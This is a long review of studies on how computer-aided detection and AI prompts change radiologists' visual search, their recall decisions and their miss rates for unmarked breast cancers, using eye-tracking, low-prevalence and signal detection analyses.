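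Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues used eye tracking to sort missed lesions into three types. In a search error, the reader never fixates on the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time or keeps going back, but still doesn't report it. When Kundel's group tracked clinicians looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Even without software, the clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

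People can look at something odd without noticing it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules failed to notice it. Those 20 looked at the gorilla for a third of a second on average.

If prompts cause misses by drawing readers' eyes away from unmarked cancers, readers should make more search errors on those cancers when they use the software. An overall measure, such as the slightly lower fixation rate that Taib and colleagues recorded, can't show whether they do.

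### Marked and unmarked letters

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe looked for a drawback of this kind in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). Their 47 observers, who had no medical training, searched for a letter T among Ls on a background of cloudy visual noise. Some used a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the targets.

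In a version of the task where the letters were hard to find, observers without CAD detected 81% of the targets. Observers with CAD detected 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones, so they missed nearly a third of the unmarked targets they could have been expected to find alone. CAD still improved detection overall because three quarters of the targets were marked, and the average with CAD works out at about 87%.

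Observers with CAD spent as much time on the task as those without it, but examined a smaller share of the image. The marks seem to have drawn their attention to the marked places, leaving less time for the rest of the image. This makes observers more likely to miss an unmarked target that is invisible until the eyes land close to it.

In the other version, the letters were easy to find but hard to tell apart. Observers with CAD again examined less of the image, but they did not do significantly worse on unmarked targets. A possible explanation is that they could spot every letter in their peripheral vision, so they looked at each one whether or not it was marked and skipped only empty background.

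On a mammogram, a faint cluster of calcium specks in dense tissue is hard to find, while a rounded mass may be easy to see but hard to tell from a cyst. If Drew's results apply to mammograms, drawing readers' eyes away should do more harm when the software misses the specks than when it misses the mass. Early CAD systems were better at marking calcium specks than masses, which would have limited this harm. But searching for letters in noise is very different from reading a mammogram, and trained readers know where in a breast to look.

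### Searching less because help is coming

Early CAD systems were labelled on the assumption that radiologists would search as thoroughly before seeing the prompts as they would without the software. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people do this. They suspected that a reader who expects prompts will treat the first search as preliminary.

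Fifty-two people without medical expertise searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, once with CAD and once without. In the CAD condition they first searched unaided and then saw the prompts, as in breast screening. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 of them.

Coverage was significantly lower before the prompts appeared than in the condition without CAD. The prompts could not yet have drawn readers' eyes, so expecting help must have been enough to reduce coverage. Readers would find it hard to notice that they were covering less. Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment in which people were no better at pointing out where they had just looked in a scene than at guessing where somebody else would have looked.

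Although observers in Du-Crow's experiment searched less of the image with CAD, they found significantly more of the marked targets, and their detection of unmarked targets did not change significantly. Relative to the variation between observers, the change in coverage was more than six times as large as the change in detection of unmarked targets. Fifty-two observers are too few to exclude a small loss in detection of unmarked targets, but a loss as large as the one in Drew's hard-to-find task would probably have shown up.

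Readers who search less therefore may not miss more. They may skip some areas where they wouldn't have found anything anyway. The observers could also look again once the prompts were on, and may have used that time to search areas they had passed over. Du-Crow's coverage result applies only to the period before the prompts, so it doesn't show how much of each image people had examined by the end.

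If radiologists search less thoroughly before they see the marks, studies that compare their decisions before and after seeing them, as the study of Second Look did, will overstate the software's benefit. Du-Crow and colleagues advise that studies of CAD's efficacy should allow for this.

### A narrower search with better results

Radiologists using a modern AI change where they look in the same way. In the eye-tracking experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 screening examinations with and without Transpara, a commercial product. Transpara put each examination in a risk category and marked suspicious regions with scores from 1 to 100. The radiologists could see the category immediately but had to click a button to see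 the marks.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 9.5% | 11.1% | Yes |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 5.4 s | 4.4 s | Yes |
| Time until the first fixation on the lesion | 3.8 s | 3.4 s | No |
| Reading time | 30.8 s | 29.4 s | No |
| Area under the curve | 0.97 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.7% | No (p = 0.06) |
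| Specificity | 91.1% | 89.0% | No |

With AI, the radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast and spent an extra second on the lesion. Their area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, rose significantly.

Gommers counted tissue as covered if it was within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, which is about 2.6 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. People can notice some abnormalities further out than that, so the coverage figures don't mean that the radiologists left 90% of the breast unseen. The reduction from 11.1% to 9.5% is more informative than either number alone.

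*Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study on the website HealthManagement, reports that radiologists covered more of the breast before they clicked for the marks than afterwards. It suggests that this order may help against automation bias, because radiologists first assess the images independently. But if the 9.5% includes everything they looked at before and after clicking, their initial search was also narrower than the unaided search, which covered 11.1%. Du-Crow's experiment also found a narrower initial search. The risk category, which the radiologists had already seen, may have contributed.

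A narrower search can be a sign of skill. Wu and Wolfe report that experts in several fields tend to look at less of an image than novices do, because they have learned which parts can't contain what they are looking for. In one study of lung scans, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue, but that area included 75% of the nodules. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer reading, describes a study that compared people with a computer program that scanned chest X-rays at random. After the first ten seconds the people covered more of the image than the program, but the extra coverage didn't significantly affect how many nodules they detected.

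A radiologist who skips part of a breast because it has no mark, though, is relying on the AI, not on the knowledge of breasts that guides an expert's choice of what to skip. That works well when the AI is right, as it nearly always was in this experiment. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. At a cut-off that flagged half the normal examinations, it would have flagged every cancer. The set can have contained few tumours that the AI rated as entirely unremarkable, so a narrower search had few chances to do harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens to a cancer like the 14 that the AI missed in Taib's test set.

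Gommers and colleagues sorted the missed cancers by Kundel's types and found that the rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ significantly with and without AI. If narrower coverage had made radiologists overlook many more tumours, search errors should have increased. But only 165 misses without AI and 115 with it were divided among the three types, and including the tumours that the AI marked would have diluted any change among those it did not mark.

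Radiologists read examinations that the AI rated low-risk faster than they did without AI, and spent longer on those rated medium-high. Gommers told RSNA that a low score "likely reassured radiologists". This is an efficient use of time, since most women who attend screening are healthy and get a low score. The danger is that a cancer the AI overlooked and scored low would get the same quick reading.

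### When prompts widen the search

Prompts don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes on the screen from the start, then again without boxes at least two weeks later. With the boxes, their eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD also drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner on colon scans but made them spend more time on the scan.

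These gaze results come only from the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked the lesion. Another 24 had a lesion with no box on it. The radiologists' detection rates imply that one of them found 14 of these 24 lesions when reading without boxes and 17 when reading with them, and another found 11 and 13. The third found 16 when reading without boxes and only 2 when reading with them.

That third radiologist agreed with the software in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the other two, and was also by far the fastest. On the correctly marked X-rays, even this reader looked at slightly more of the lungs when the boxes were on. A reader can evidently search marked images more widely and still miss almost everything the software leaves out. The third radiologist may have searched less when no box appeared, or simply made it a rule to report whatever had a box. Three readers are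 too few to show how common this behaviour is, but averaging their results would have hidden it.

### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

Unmarked cancers are also at a disadvantage because readers almost never come across one. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that drew attention to this effect. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

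Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner, which is nearly always the right decision when nearly every image is empty. In one eye-tracking experiment with rare targets, most misses occurred because people gave up before their eyes reached the target. People also become stricter about what they report, so they pass over ambiguous shapes that they would have called targets when targets were common.

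Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They added them slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases compared with the usual 0.3%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the women had cancer.

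The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False positives were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% versus 27%), as one would expect if the readers were stricter there, but the difference was not significant.

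The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no other work to do. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but a busy clinic also has interruptions and time pressure. Radiologists in a clinic would notice if the share of cancers were raised to 50%, so it is hard to separate the effect of how common cancer is from the effect of the setting.

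Other evidence is less clear. David Gur and colleagues varied how common abnormalities were in a laboratory set of chest images and found almost no effect on the area under the ROC curve. But that area depends only on how well readers rank the cases, so it can't show whether they have become stricter. When Gur's group reanalysed the data, they found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as expected if strictness had changed.

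As the figures from Gilbert's study showed, cancer is even rarer among mammograms that CAD does not prompt. A reader who has learned this from experience has reason to search an unprompted mammogram less thoroughly and to demand stronger evidence before recalling the woman. This is an ordinary response to rarity and doesn't require blind trust in the software. A better system strengthens the effect, because the fewer cancers it misses, the rarer they are among unprompted mammograms.

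### Prompts and rarity together

Kunar and colleagues tested the effects of prompts and of cancer's rarity in the same experiments. They pasted images of tumours into normal mammograms and asked participants, who were mostly in their early twenties and not trained readers, to decide as quickly and accurately as possible whether each image contained one. In some experiments a red box, standing in for a CAD prompt, appeared together with the image. The box was on the tumour in 60% of the images with cancer, somewhere else in 20% and absent in the remaining 20%. Each experiment used a different group of 24 people.

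The table gives the share of cancers that readers missed. Cancers appeared in 2% of the images in the low-prevalence condition and half of the images in the high-prevalence condition.

| Task | No CAD in the experiment | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, rare | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| One known cancer, common | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
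| Several kinds of mass, rare | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| Several kinds of mass, common | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |

The clearest loss is in the first row, where participants looked for one particular cancer that rarely appeared. They missed 25.8% of the cancers that CAD had not boxed, significantly more than the 10.2% that another group missed without CAD. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, saying that people came to expect a box around any cancer.

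The rarity of cancers explains why a box in the wrong place did less harm than no box. Overreliance alone doesn't explain the difference, since a wrong box also draws the eyes away from the cancer. In the rare condition, 6.4% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of those without, so a box anywhere was a reason to examine the image carefully, and its absence was a reason to move on. The response times fit this account. Participants spent an average of 0.67 seconds on empty images without a box, whereas the group that never saw boxes spent 0.93 seconds on empty images.

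The pattern changed when participants had to look for any of four cancers or four benign masses, which is closer to what a radiologist does. A box in the wrong place now did more harm than no box. The low-prevalence effect also disappeared, but only because performance got worse when targets were common, so participants missed about as many cancers as when targets were rare. Kunar's group repeated the common condition with people who had never done the rare one, in case habits had carried over, and still found no low-prevalence effect. They suggest that people who have to keep many possible targets in mind rely on the box to save effort, however common the targets are.

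The loss did not appear for rare cancers without a box. Participants missed 16.3% of them, no more than the 20.0% missed by the group without CAD. This is encouraging because, in some respects, this condition is the most like screening. But these participants also reported a mass on 32% of the empty images without a box, compared with 13% in the group without CAD. People who say "yes" that often will catch more cancers without searching any better, so there could still be a real loss despite the low miss rate.

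None of these people read mammograms as a radiologist would. They typically spent between half a second and two and a half seconds on an image, and their errors had no consequences for them. With so little time, a box could easily determine where they looked. An experienced reader who spends half a minute on four images has many more chances to find an unmarked tumour. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Wolfe asking for AI to be tested in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, because "prevalence has a significant effect on search behavior".

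Kunar's participants also made mistakes when they had to say whether a mass they had found was cancerous or benign. In the first experiment that combined boxes with several kinds of mass, they correctly classified 74% of the cancers they found when there was no box, but only 60% when there was a box somewhere else. They may have taken the box to mean that anything outside it was harmless. The same laboratory has seen this drop in accuracy in some later experiments but not in others, according to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. A more thorough search would not have prevented these errors, because the participants had already found the cancers.

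## How a missing prompt changes the decision to recall

A reader may also see the tumour but, being unsure about it, decide against recall because the software has not marked it. Manufacturers tell radiologists not to do this, but radiologists have described doing it since the 1990s.

For *Prompting in practice*, Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998) watched and interviewed five radiologists at a Scottish screening centre who were trying out a prompting system called PROMAM. During training, the researchers had told the radiologists to use prompts only as cues to examine a region, and to judge what they found there from the film alone. Even so, the radiologists said they had sometimes found a missing prompt reassuring, and one added that "it might just be falsely reassuring sometimes".

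These remarks mostly concerned decisions the radiologists had already made, and a missing prompt does no harm if it only confirms a decision. But Hartswood and colleagues also compared recalls across 2,002 archived cases, each of which one radiologist read with prompts and another read without. The software had not correctly marked the feature behind 34 of the recalls made only by the reader with prompts, and 65 of those made only by the reader without. We would expect this difference if missing prompts discouraged recall, but different people read the two versions, and the recalls were also checked differently. Readers with prompts recorded for themselves whether a prompt was correct, while other people judged this afterwards for the readers without.

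A reader could follow the instructions exactly and still depend on the prompts. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who expects prompts may provisionally pass a doubtful case that they would have recalled without the software, because a prompt can still change their mind. If no prompt appears, the provisional decision stands. The reader has never withdrawn a recall, and may not notice that the software affected the decision.

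### A trial with no average effect

The best evidence that a missing prompt reassures readers comes from the British trial of the ImageChecker, which seemed at first to show that prompts had no effect. For *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in an order randomised for each reader. The set contained 120 normal cases, 40 cancers that screening had detected, and 20 interval cancers that readers had missed.

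In Taylor and colleagues' first experiment, neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly. They then ran a second experiment designed to favour the software, with 35 readers and 120 cases. Each of the 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers preferred to include cancers that the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance. One reason they gave for the disappointing results was that prompts cannot help readers judge what they have found.

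The City University team obtained the data from the first experiment and found signs that readers had used prompts to help decide whether to recall. Readers in that experiment could answer "recall", "no recall", or one of two intermediate options that meant the case needed discussion. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) looked at normal cases on which a reader had given an intermediate answer without CAD, in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. With CAD, the same reader tended to move closer to "no recall", the correct answer.

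This could have happened even if the software had no effect. Some hesitation is due to chance, so readers will probably hesitate less when they reread normal cases they hesitated over once. A later analysis by Alberdi and colleagues avoids this problem by grouping cases by what the software did, not by how the reader first answered. The table shows how often readers made the wrong decision.

| Cases | Wrong without CAD | Wrong with CAD | Significant difference? |
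|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% | Yes |
| Normal, with prompts | 18.9% | 20.0% | No |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 14.0% | 12.4% | No |
| Cancer, not correctly marked | 57.1% | 59.4% | No |

With CAD, readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts and slightly more of those whose mammograms had prompts. A general reluctance to recall would have reduced both figures. Because the same people read the same films in random order, this is much better evidence that the absence of prompts reassures readers than the London comparison of two different groups. Here the reassurance was beneficial because it reduced unnecessary recalls.

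The trial could not show whether this led readers to miss cancers, because the last row of the table combines unmarked cancers with incorrectly marked ones, and only four or five of the 60 cancers had no prompts at all.

Readers may have done worse with CAD on cancers it did not correctly prompt. Their decisions on these cancers got worse with CAD 89 times and better 73 times, whereas on correctly marked cancers they got worse 113 times and better 147 times. The difference between the two groups of cancers was significant (p = 0.03), but the test treated the decisions as independent even though they came from 50 readers and 60 cancers. The trial's finding of no average effect may therefore combine a small gain on some cancers with a small loss on others.

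### What readers marked on the page

Readers in the trial had also marked suspicious features on a diagram or printout and rated each from 1 to 5. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, traced these marks onto transparencies to see which fell on the cancer. They analysed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist had identified 82 malignant features in these cancers. The software had correctly marked 48, put the wrong type of prompt on one and left 33 unmarked.

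With CAD, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to mark a correctly prompted feature and 2.0 points more likely to rate it at least 3, the level at which recall became likely. When a feature had no correct prompt, they were 4.7 points less likely to mark it and 3.7 points less likely to rate it at least 3. All four changes were significant, and across all 82 features the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The losses are small, but they concern the tumour itself, so they cannot come from readers recalling a woman for something else.

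If readers still noted unprompted features but worried about them less, ratings of 1 or 2 should have become more common. Instead, these ratings became about one point less common. Readers may have stopped noticing the features, but the forms aren't enough to establish this. Readers were told to mark only what seemed indicative of cancer or in need of investigation, so they had no reason to record a shadow they noticed and dismissed.

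Prompts affected how readers interpreted the images. When the software put a false prompt on healthy tissue, readers were 12.3 points more likely to mark that tissue and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. In separate think-aloud observations, which Alberdi and colleagues also report, one reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The observers saw other readers treat a missing prompt as evidence against recalling a woman.

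### Did the best readers lose most?

A missing prompt can prevent a recall only if the reader would otherwise have recalled the woman. When a tumour is difficult to detect, that reader is more likely to be a good one, because weaker readers miss it anyway. Missing prompts could therefore harm the performance of good readers most, even though they need the software least.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, found this pattern in the same trial. They measured each reader's discriminating ability without CAD, as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled. They classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without CAD. The 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD than without it. The six most discriminating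 readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The software had failed to mark most of these difficult cancers correctly.

A loss of 14.5 percentage points on 15 cancers is about two cancers per reader. It is also the most extreme result of the analysis, which was exploratory because the researchers chose where to divide the readers and cases after seeing where CAD seemed to help and hurt. Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference between more and less able readers in the original trial and found none.

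Regression to the mean could explain much of the loss. The six readers qualified as the best on their results without CAD, which were presumably partly luck. Without CAD they recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. If that whole lead were luck, we would expect their rate to fall by 11 points on any second reading, with or without CAD.

Povyakalo and colleagues think regression to the mean had little influence, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But a p-value of 0.08 with only 50 readers is poor evidence that the two were unrelated. The analysis of individual features dealt with regression to the mean better, because it rated readers on both of their readings together. It also found a loss among the top 10% to 20% of readers, but on features that the software had marked correctly. A missing prompt can't have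 caused that loss, though something else about CAD, such as the distraction of false prompts, may hinder very good readers.

### When reassurance is reasonable

A reader who is reassured by a missing prompt is not necessarily making a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change an estimate of risk:

odds of cancer after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a mammogram with no prompts is how often it occurs in women with cancer divided by how often it occurs in women without cancer. In the British trial's three sets of cases, about 8% of cancers and 21% of normal cases had no prompts, taking the midpoints of the ranges that Alberdi and colleagues give. The ratio is therefore about 0.38.

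Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have cancer. The software would put no prompts on the mammograms of 56 women with cancer and about 20,850 women without it. A woman whose mammogram has no prompts then has a risk of cancer of about 2.7 per 1,000, compared with 7 per 1,000 before the software ran. For a woman with at least one prompt, the risk is 8.1 per 1,000.

Because the older software marked nearly every mammogram, a prompt somewhere on the image hardly changes the risk of cancer, whereas the absence of any prompt lowers it by about 60%. Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers had learned this from experience and were rational to pay attention to missing prompts.

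The figure of 2.7 is rough, since the 8% rests on four or five cancers. The team's later paper implies that 17.5% of normal cases had no prompts, not 21%, which would raise the risk to 3.2 per 1,000. The risk also depends on which cancers we count. Gilbert and colleagues included cancers diagnosed years after the mammogram, and the software had put no prompts on 35% of cancers and 36% of normal cases, so by that count a missing prompt barely changes the probability of cancer. A missing prompt is evidence against a tumour visible on the current film, but it has almost no bearing on whether the woman will develop cancer later.

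Readers who follow an instruction to ignore missing prompts discard useful information about the film they are reading. Alberdi and colleagues call such an instruction potentially "normatively incorrect", meaning that even a reader who followed it perfectly would make worse decisions. They also doubt that anyone could follow it, because the reaction to a missing prompt may be involuntary. They would rather teach readers a rule that gives missing prompts about the right weight.

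The argument for the instruction is that it is safe if readers follow it, and that nobody has shown they can weigh missing prompts correctly in the few seconds they spend on each case.

### When it becomes a mistake

The likelihood ratio of 0.38 is an average over all cancers, including obvious ones that the software nearly always marks. But readers look for reassurance when a sign is ambiguous, and the software is much less reliable on tumours with such signs. In the trial, readers without CAD missed 57% of the cancers that the software failed to prompt correctly, compared with 14% of those it prompted correctly. The software also left 33 of the 82 features of less obvious cancers (40%) without any prompt.

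A reader who sees a faint, poorly defined shadow has already counted its faintness as a reason to doubt that it is cancer. If the software left the shadow unmarked because it was faint, the missing prompt adds little new evidence, and a reader who treats it as an independent opinion counts the faintness twice.

Suppose a reader judges from the film that a shadow has a 5% chance of being cancer, and recalls any woman whose risk is above 3%. If the reader applies the average ratio of 0.38, the risk falls to 2% and the reader does not recall her. But if the software leaves unmarked 40% of tumours like this and 60% of the harmless shadows that resemble them, the ratio is 0.67, the risk falls only to 3.4%, and the reader should still recall her. The 60% is invented, because none of these studies measured how often the software marks harmless shadows that make readers hesitate. A reader would need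 that figure to know how much weight to give a missing prompt.

Readers also make a mistake when they let a missing prompt override a plainly suspicious sign. If the chance of cancer based on the film is 50%, even the overgenerous likelihood ratio of 0.38 lowers it only to 28%, far above any sensible threshold for recall. A missing prompt should therefore change decisions only in borderline cases. If readers fail to recall tumours that they would confidently have recalled without the software, they are giving it too much weight or have not seen the tumour properly.

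### A stricter threshold or poorer discrimination

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether reassurance is the whole explanation. In the theory's simplest form, every mammogram gives the reader some level of suspicion. The levels for normal cases and for cancers form two partly overlapping bell curves of the same width, with the cancer curve centred higher. The reader recalls every woman whose mammogram raises suspicion above a threshold.

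The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It describes how well the reader can tell cancers from normal cases, regardless of how willing they are to recall:

d′ = z(share of cancers recalled) − z(share of normal cases recalled)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1.

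If a missing prompt reassures readers equally whenever it occurs, they apply a stricter threshold for recall to every unprompted case. They recall fewer women with cancer and fewer without it, but their ability to distinguish the two groups (d′) stays the same. If readers instead search less carefully or stop sooner, they collect less evidence from the tumours they overlook, and d′ falls.

In the London experiment, readers without CAD recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers and 12% of the normal cases that had no prompts, while readers with CAD recalled 21% and 6%. The z-values are −0.100 and −1.175 for readers without CAD, which gives a d′ of 1.07, and −0.806 and −1.555 for readers with CAD, which gives a d′ of 0.75.

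Readers with CAD recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers and 6% of the normal cases. If they had differed from readers without CAD only in using a stricter threshold, they would have recalled about 32% of these cancers at the same recall rate for normal cases. The stricter threshold therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 25-percentage-point drop in recall of these cancers, and poorer discrimination for the other 11.

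The table shows the calculation repeated without the four unmarked cancers that were probably not visible on the films, and again for cases where the software prompted only the wrong places.

| Cases | d′ without CAD | d′ with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| No prompts, probably invisible cancers removed | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| Prompts only in the wrong places | 1.54 | 1.48 |

Excluding the invisible cancers halves the drop in d′, and a stricter threshold for recall then explains most of the loss in detection. When prompts were in the wrong places, the stricter threshold explains nearly all of the loss. But the two groups of readers may have differed for reasons unrelated to the software.

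The difference between 1.07 and 0.75 could also easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.2 even if we treat every decision as independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because all the decisions on unmarked cancers concern the same nine tumours.

Pooling the readers' results can also lower d′ even if no individual reader's d′ fell. If some readers become much stricter about recall when there is no prompt and others take no notice, the pooled results suggest poorer discrimination, although each reader can still tell cancers from normal cases as well as before. Sensitivity did vary slightly more among the readers with CAD (27% to 70%) than among the unaided readers (50% to 87%).

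Assuming that the two curves have the same width probably overstates how much of the loss a stricter threshold explains. Tumours range from obvious to nearly invisible, so their curve is likely to be wider, and a stricter threshold would then cause fewer missed cancers than the simple model predicts. Poorer discrimination would explain more of the loss.

The eye-tracking figures from Taib and colleagues are averages over whole examinations, so they can't settle the matter either. Even with figures for each missed tumour, researchers would need to know how suspicious the tumour had seemed to the reader before the reader saw that the software hadn't marked it.

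## How often cancers go unmarked and how gains and losses add up

Judging CAD's effect on a whole screening programme means weighing the cancers that readers recall only because of a prompt against those they miss because there was no prompt. Both numbers depend on which tumours the software tends to leave unmarked.

### Cancers that early CAD left unmarked

In CADET II, a British trial that compared double reading with a single reader using CAD, readers found 227 cancers among 28,204 women. CAD correctly prompted all the cancers that appeared as microcalcifications, 87% of masses and 80% of asymmetric densities, which are areas denser than the matching part of the other breast. Its lowest rate was 50%, for parenchymal deformities, where the tissue looks pulled out of its usual pattern without forming a lump.

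Deformities made up only 6% of the cancers, though, while masses made up 66%. These rates imply that CAD left about 28 of the 227 cancers unmarked, including about 20 masses and seven deformities. A reader who distrusted CAD only on deformities would therefore have been alert to just a quarter of its misses. CAD prompted 93% of masses with radiating spikes and 80% of masses with vague edges, a difference just short of statistical significance.

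CAD therefore left about 12% of these cancers unmarked. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), a prospective evaluation of 21,349 mammograms, CAD correctly marked 86 of 113 cancers, leaving about 24% unmarked, twice the earlier rate. Neither rate includes tumours that both the readers and the software missed at the time.

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested CAD on cancers that screening had missed. They took the earlier, supposedly negative mammograms of 31 women in Florence who developed cancer within two years. Eleven of the tumours were clearly visible on those films even to someone who didn't know where to look, and CAD marked 10 of them. The other 20 had left only minimal signs, which are much easier to see in hindsight, and CAD marked five. (The paper also gives a total of 16 marked cancers,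 but its other figures agree with 15.)

The same software had marked 94% of screen-detected cancers in the team's previous study. It did about as well on tumours that readers had plainly overlooked, but poorly on tumours that had barely begun to show. Most of the films showed each breast from only one angle, which probably lowered its score. The software also marked something on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women in the set.

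### Cancers that current AI leaves unmarked

Ok Hee Woo of Korea University Guro Hospital and colleagues ran Lunit's software, a version of the product that Taib's readers used, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* that the AI failed to mark the right place for 154 of the cancers, or 14%.

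Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the AI had missed then judged whether each one was visible enough to act on. They considered 95 of the 154 actionable. The AI missed 56 of these because of overlying dense tissue, and 22 lay outside the zones where breast tissue usually appears on the image. Another 12 appeared as distortions of the tissue and five as faint, shapeless calcifications. If the radiologists judged correctly, missing prompts put only these 95 at risk of being overlooked, about 9% of all the cancers. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports that radiologists also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed, so they found roughly 100 of the 154.

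The unmarked cancers tended to be less advanced. Hall (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that 82% were no larger than 2 centimetres, compared with 61% of those the AI detected, and 18% had spread to the armpit lymph nodes, compared with 31%. Women with unmarked cancers were also five years younger on average. The AI missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, the common type that responds to hormones, but 9% of HER2-enriched cancers, which often come with calcifications. These misses still matter because screening exists largely to find small tumours before they spread.

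The 14% may not apply to an ordinary screening programme. More than 70% of the women had dense breasts, which probably raised the AI's miss rate, but more than 40% of the cases were in BI-RADS category 5, the most suspicious rating a radiologist can give, which probably lowered it. The researchers also left out cancers that had not yet become invasive.

Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a similar pattern with another product, Transpara. Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the cancers it missed were commonly small and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes.

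The share of unmarked cancers is much higher among interval cancers, as it was with early CAD. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) describes an algorithm that could have found up to a third of them on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The algorithm would still have left at least two thirds unmarked, though many of those tumours may not have been visible at the time.

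### The price of a lower threshold

A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but adds false prompts, because some healthy tissue scores as high as some cancers. Lowering it further usually adds more false prompts for each additional cancer marked, because the cancers still unmarked look most like healthy tissue.

The UCLA study shows how steeply recall rates can rise. Transpara sorted 26,693 digital mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Chen's team compared the results with the decisions of radiologists who had not used AI, and with cancers that a state registry recorded within a year. The table uses figures from AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. For the AI, "recalled" means the share of examinations it classified as positive.

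| Who or what decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 88.6% | 93.3% | 7.2% |
| AI, only elevated risk counts as positive | 74.4% | 86.3% | 14.0% |
| AI, intermediate risk also counts | 94.0% | 58.6% | 41.8% |

These percentages imply roughly 150 cancers. The elevated category contained about 110 of them and 3,625 false positives, or about 33 false positives per cancer. Including the intermediate category added about 30 cancers and 7,365 false positives, or about 250 false positives per additional cancer. Transpara's categories apply to whole examinations, but a threshold for marks involves the same kind of trade-off.

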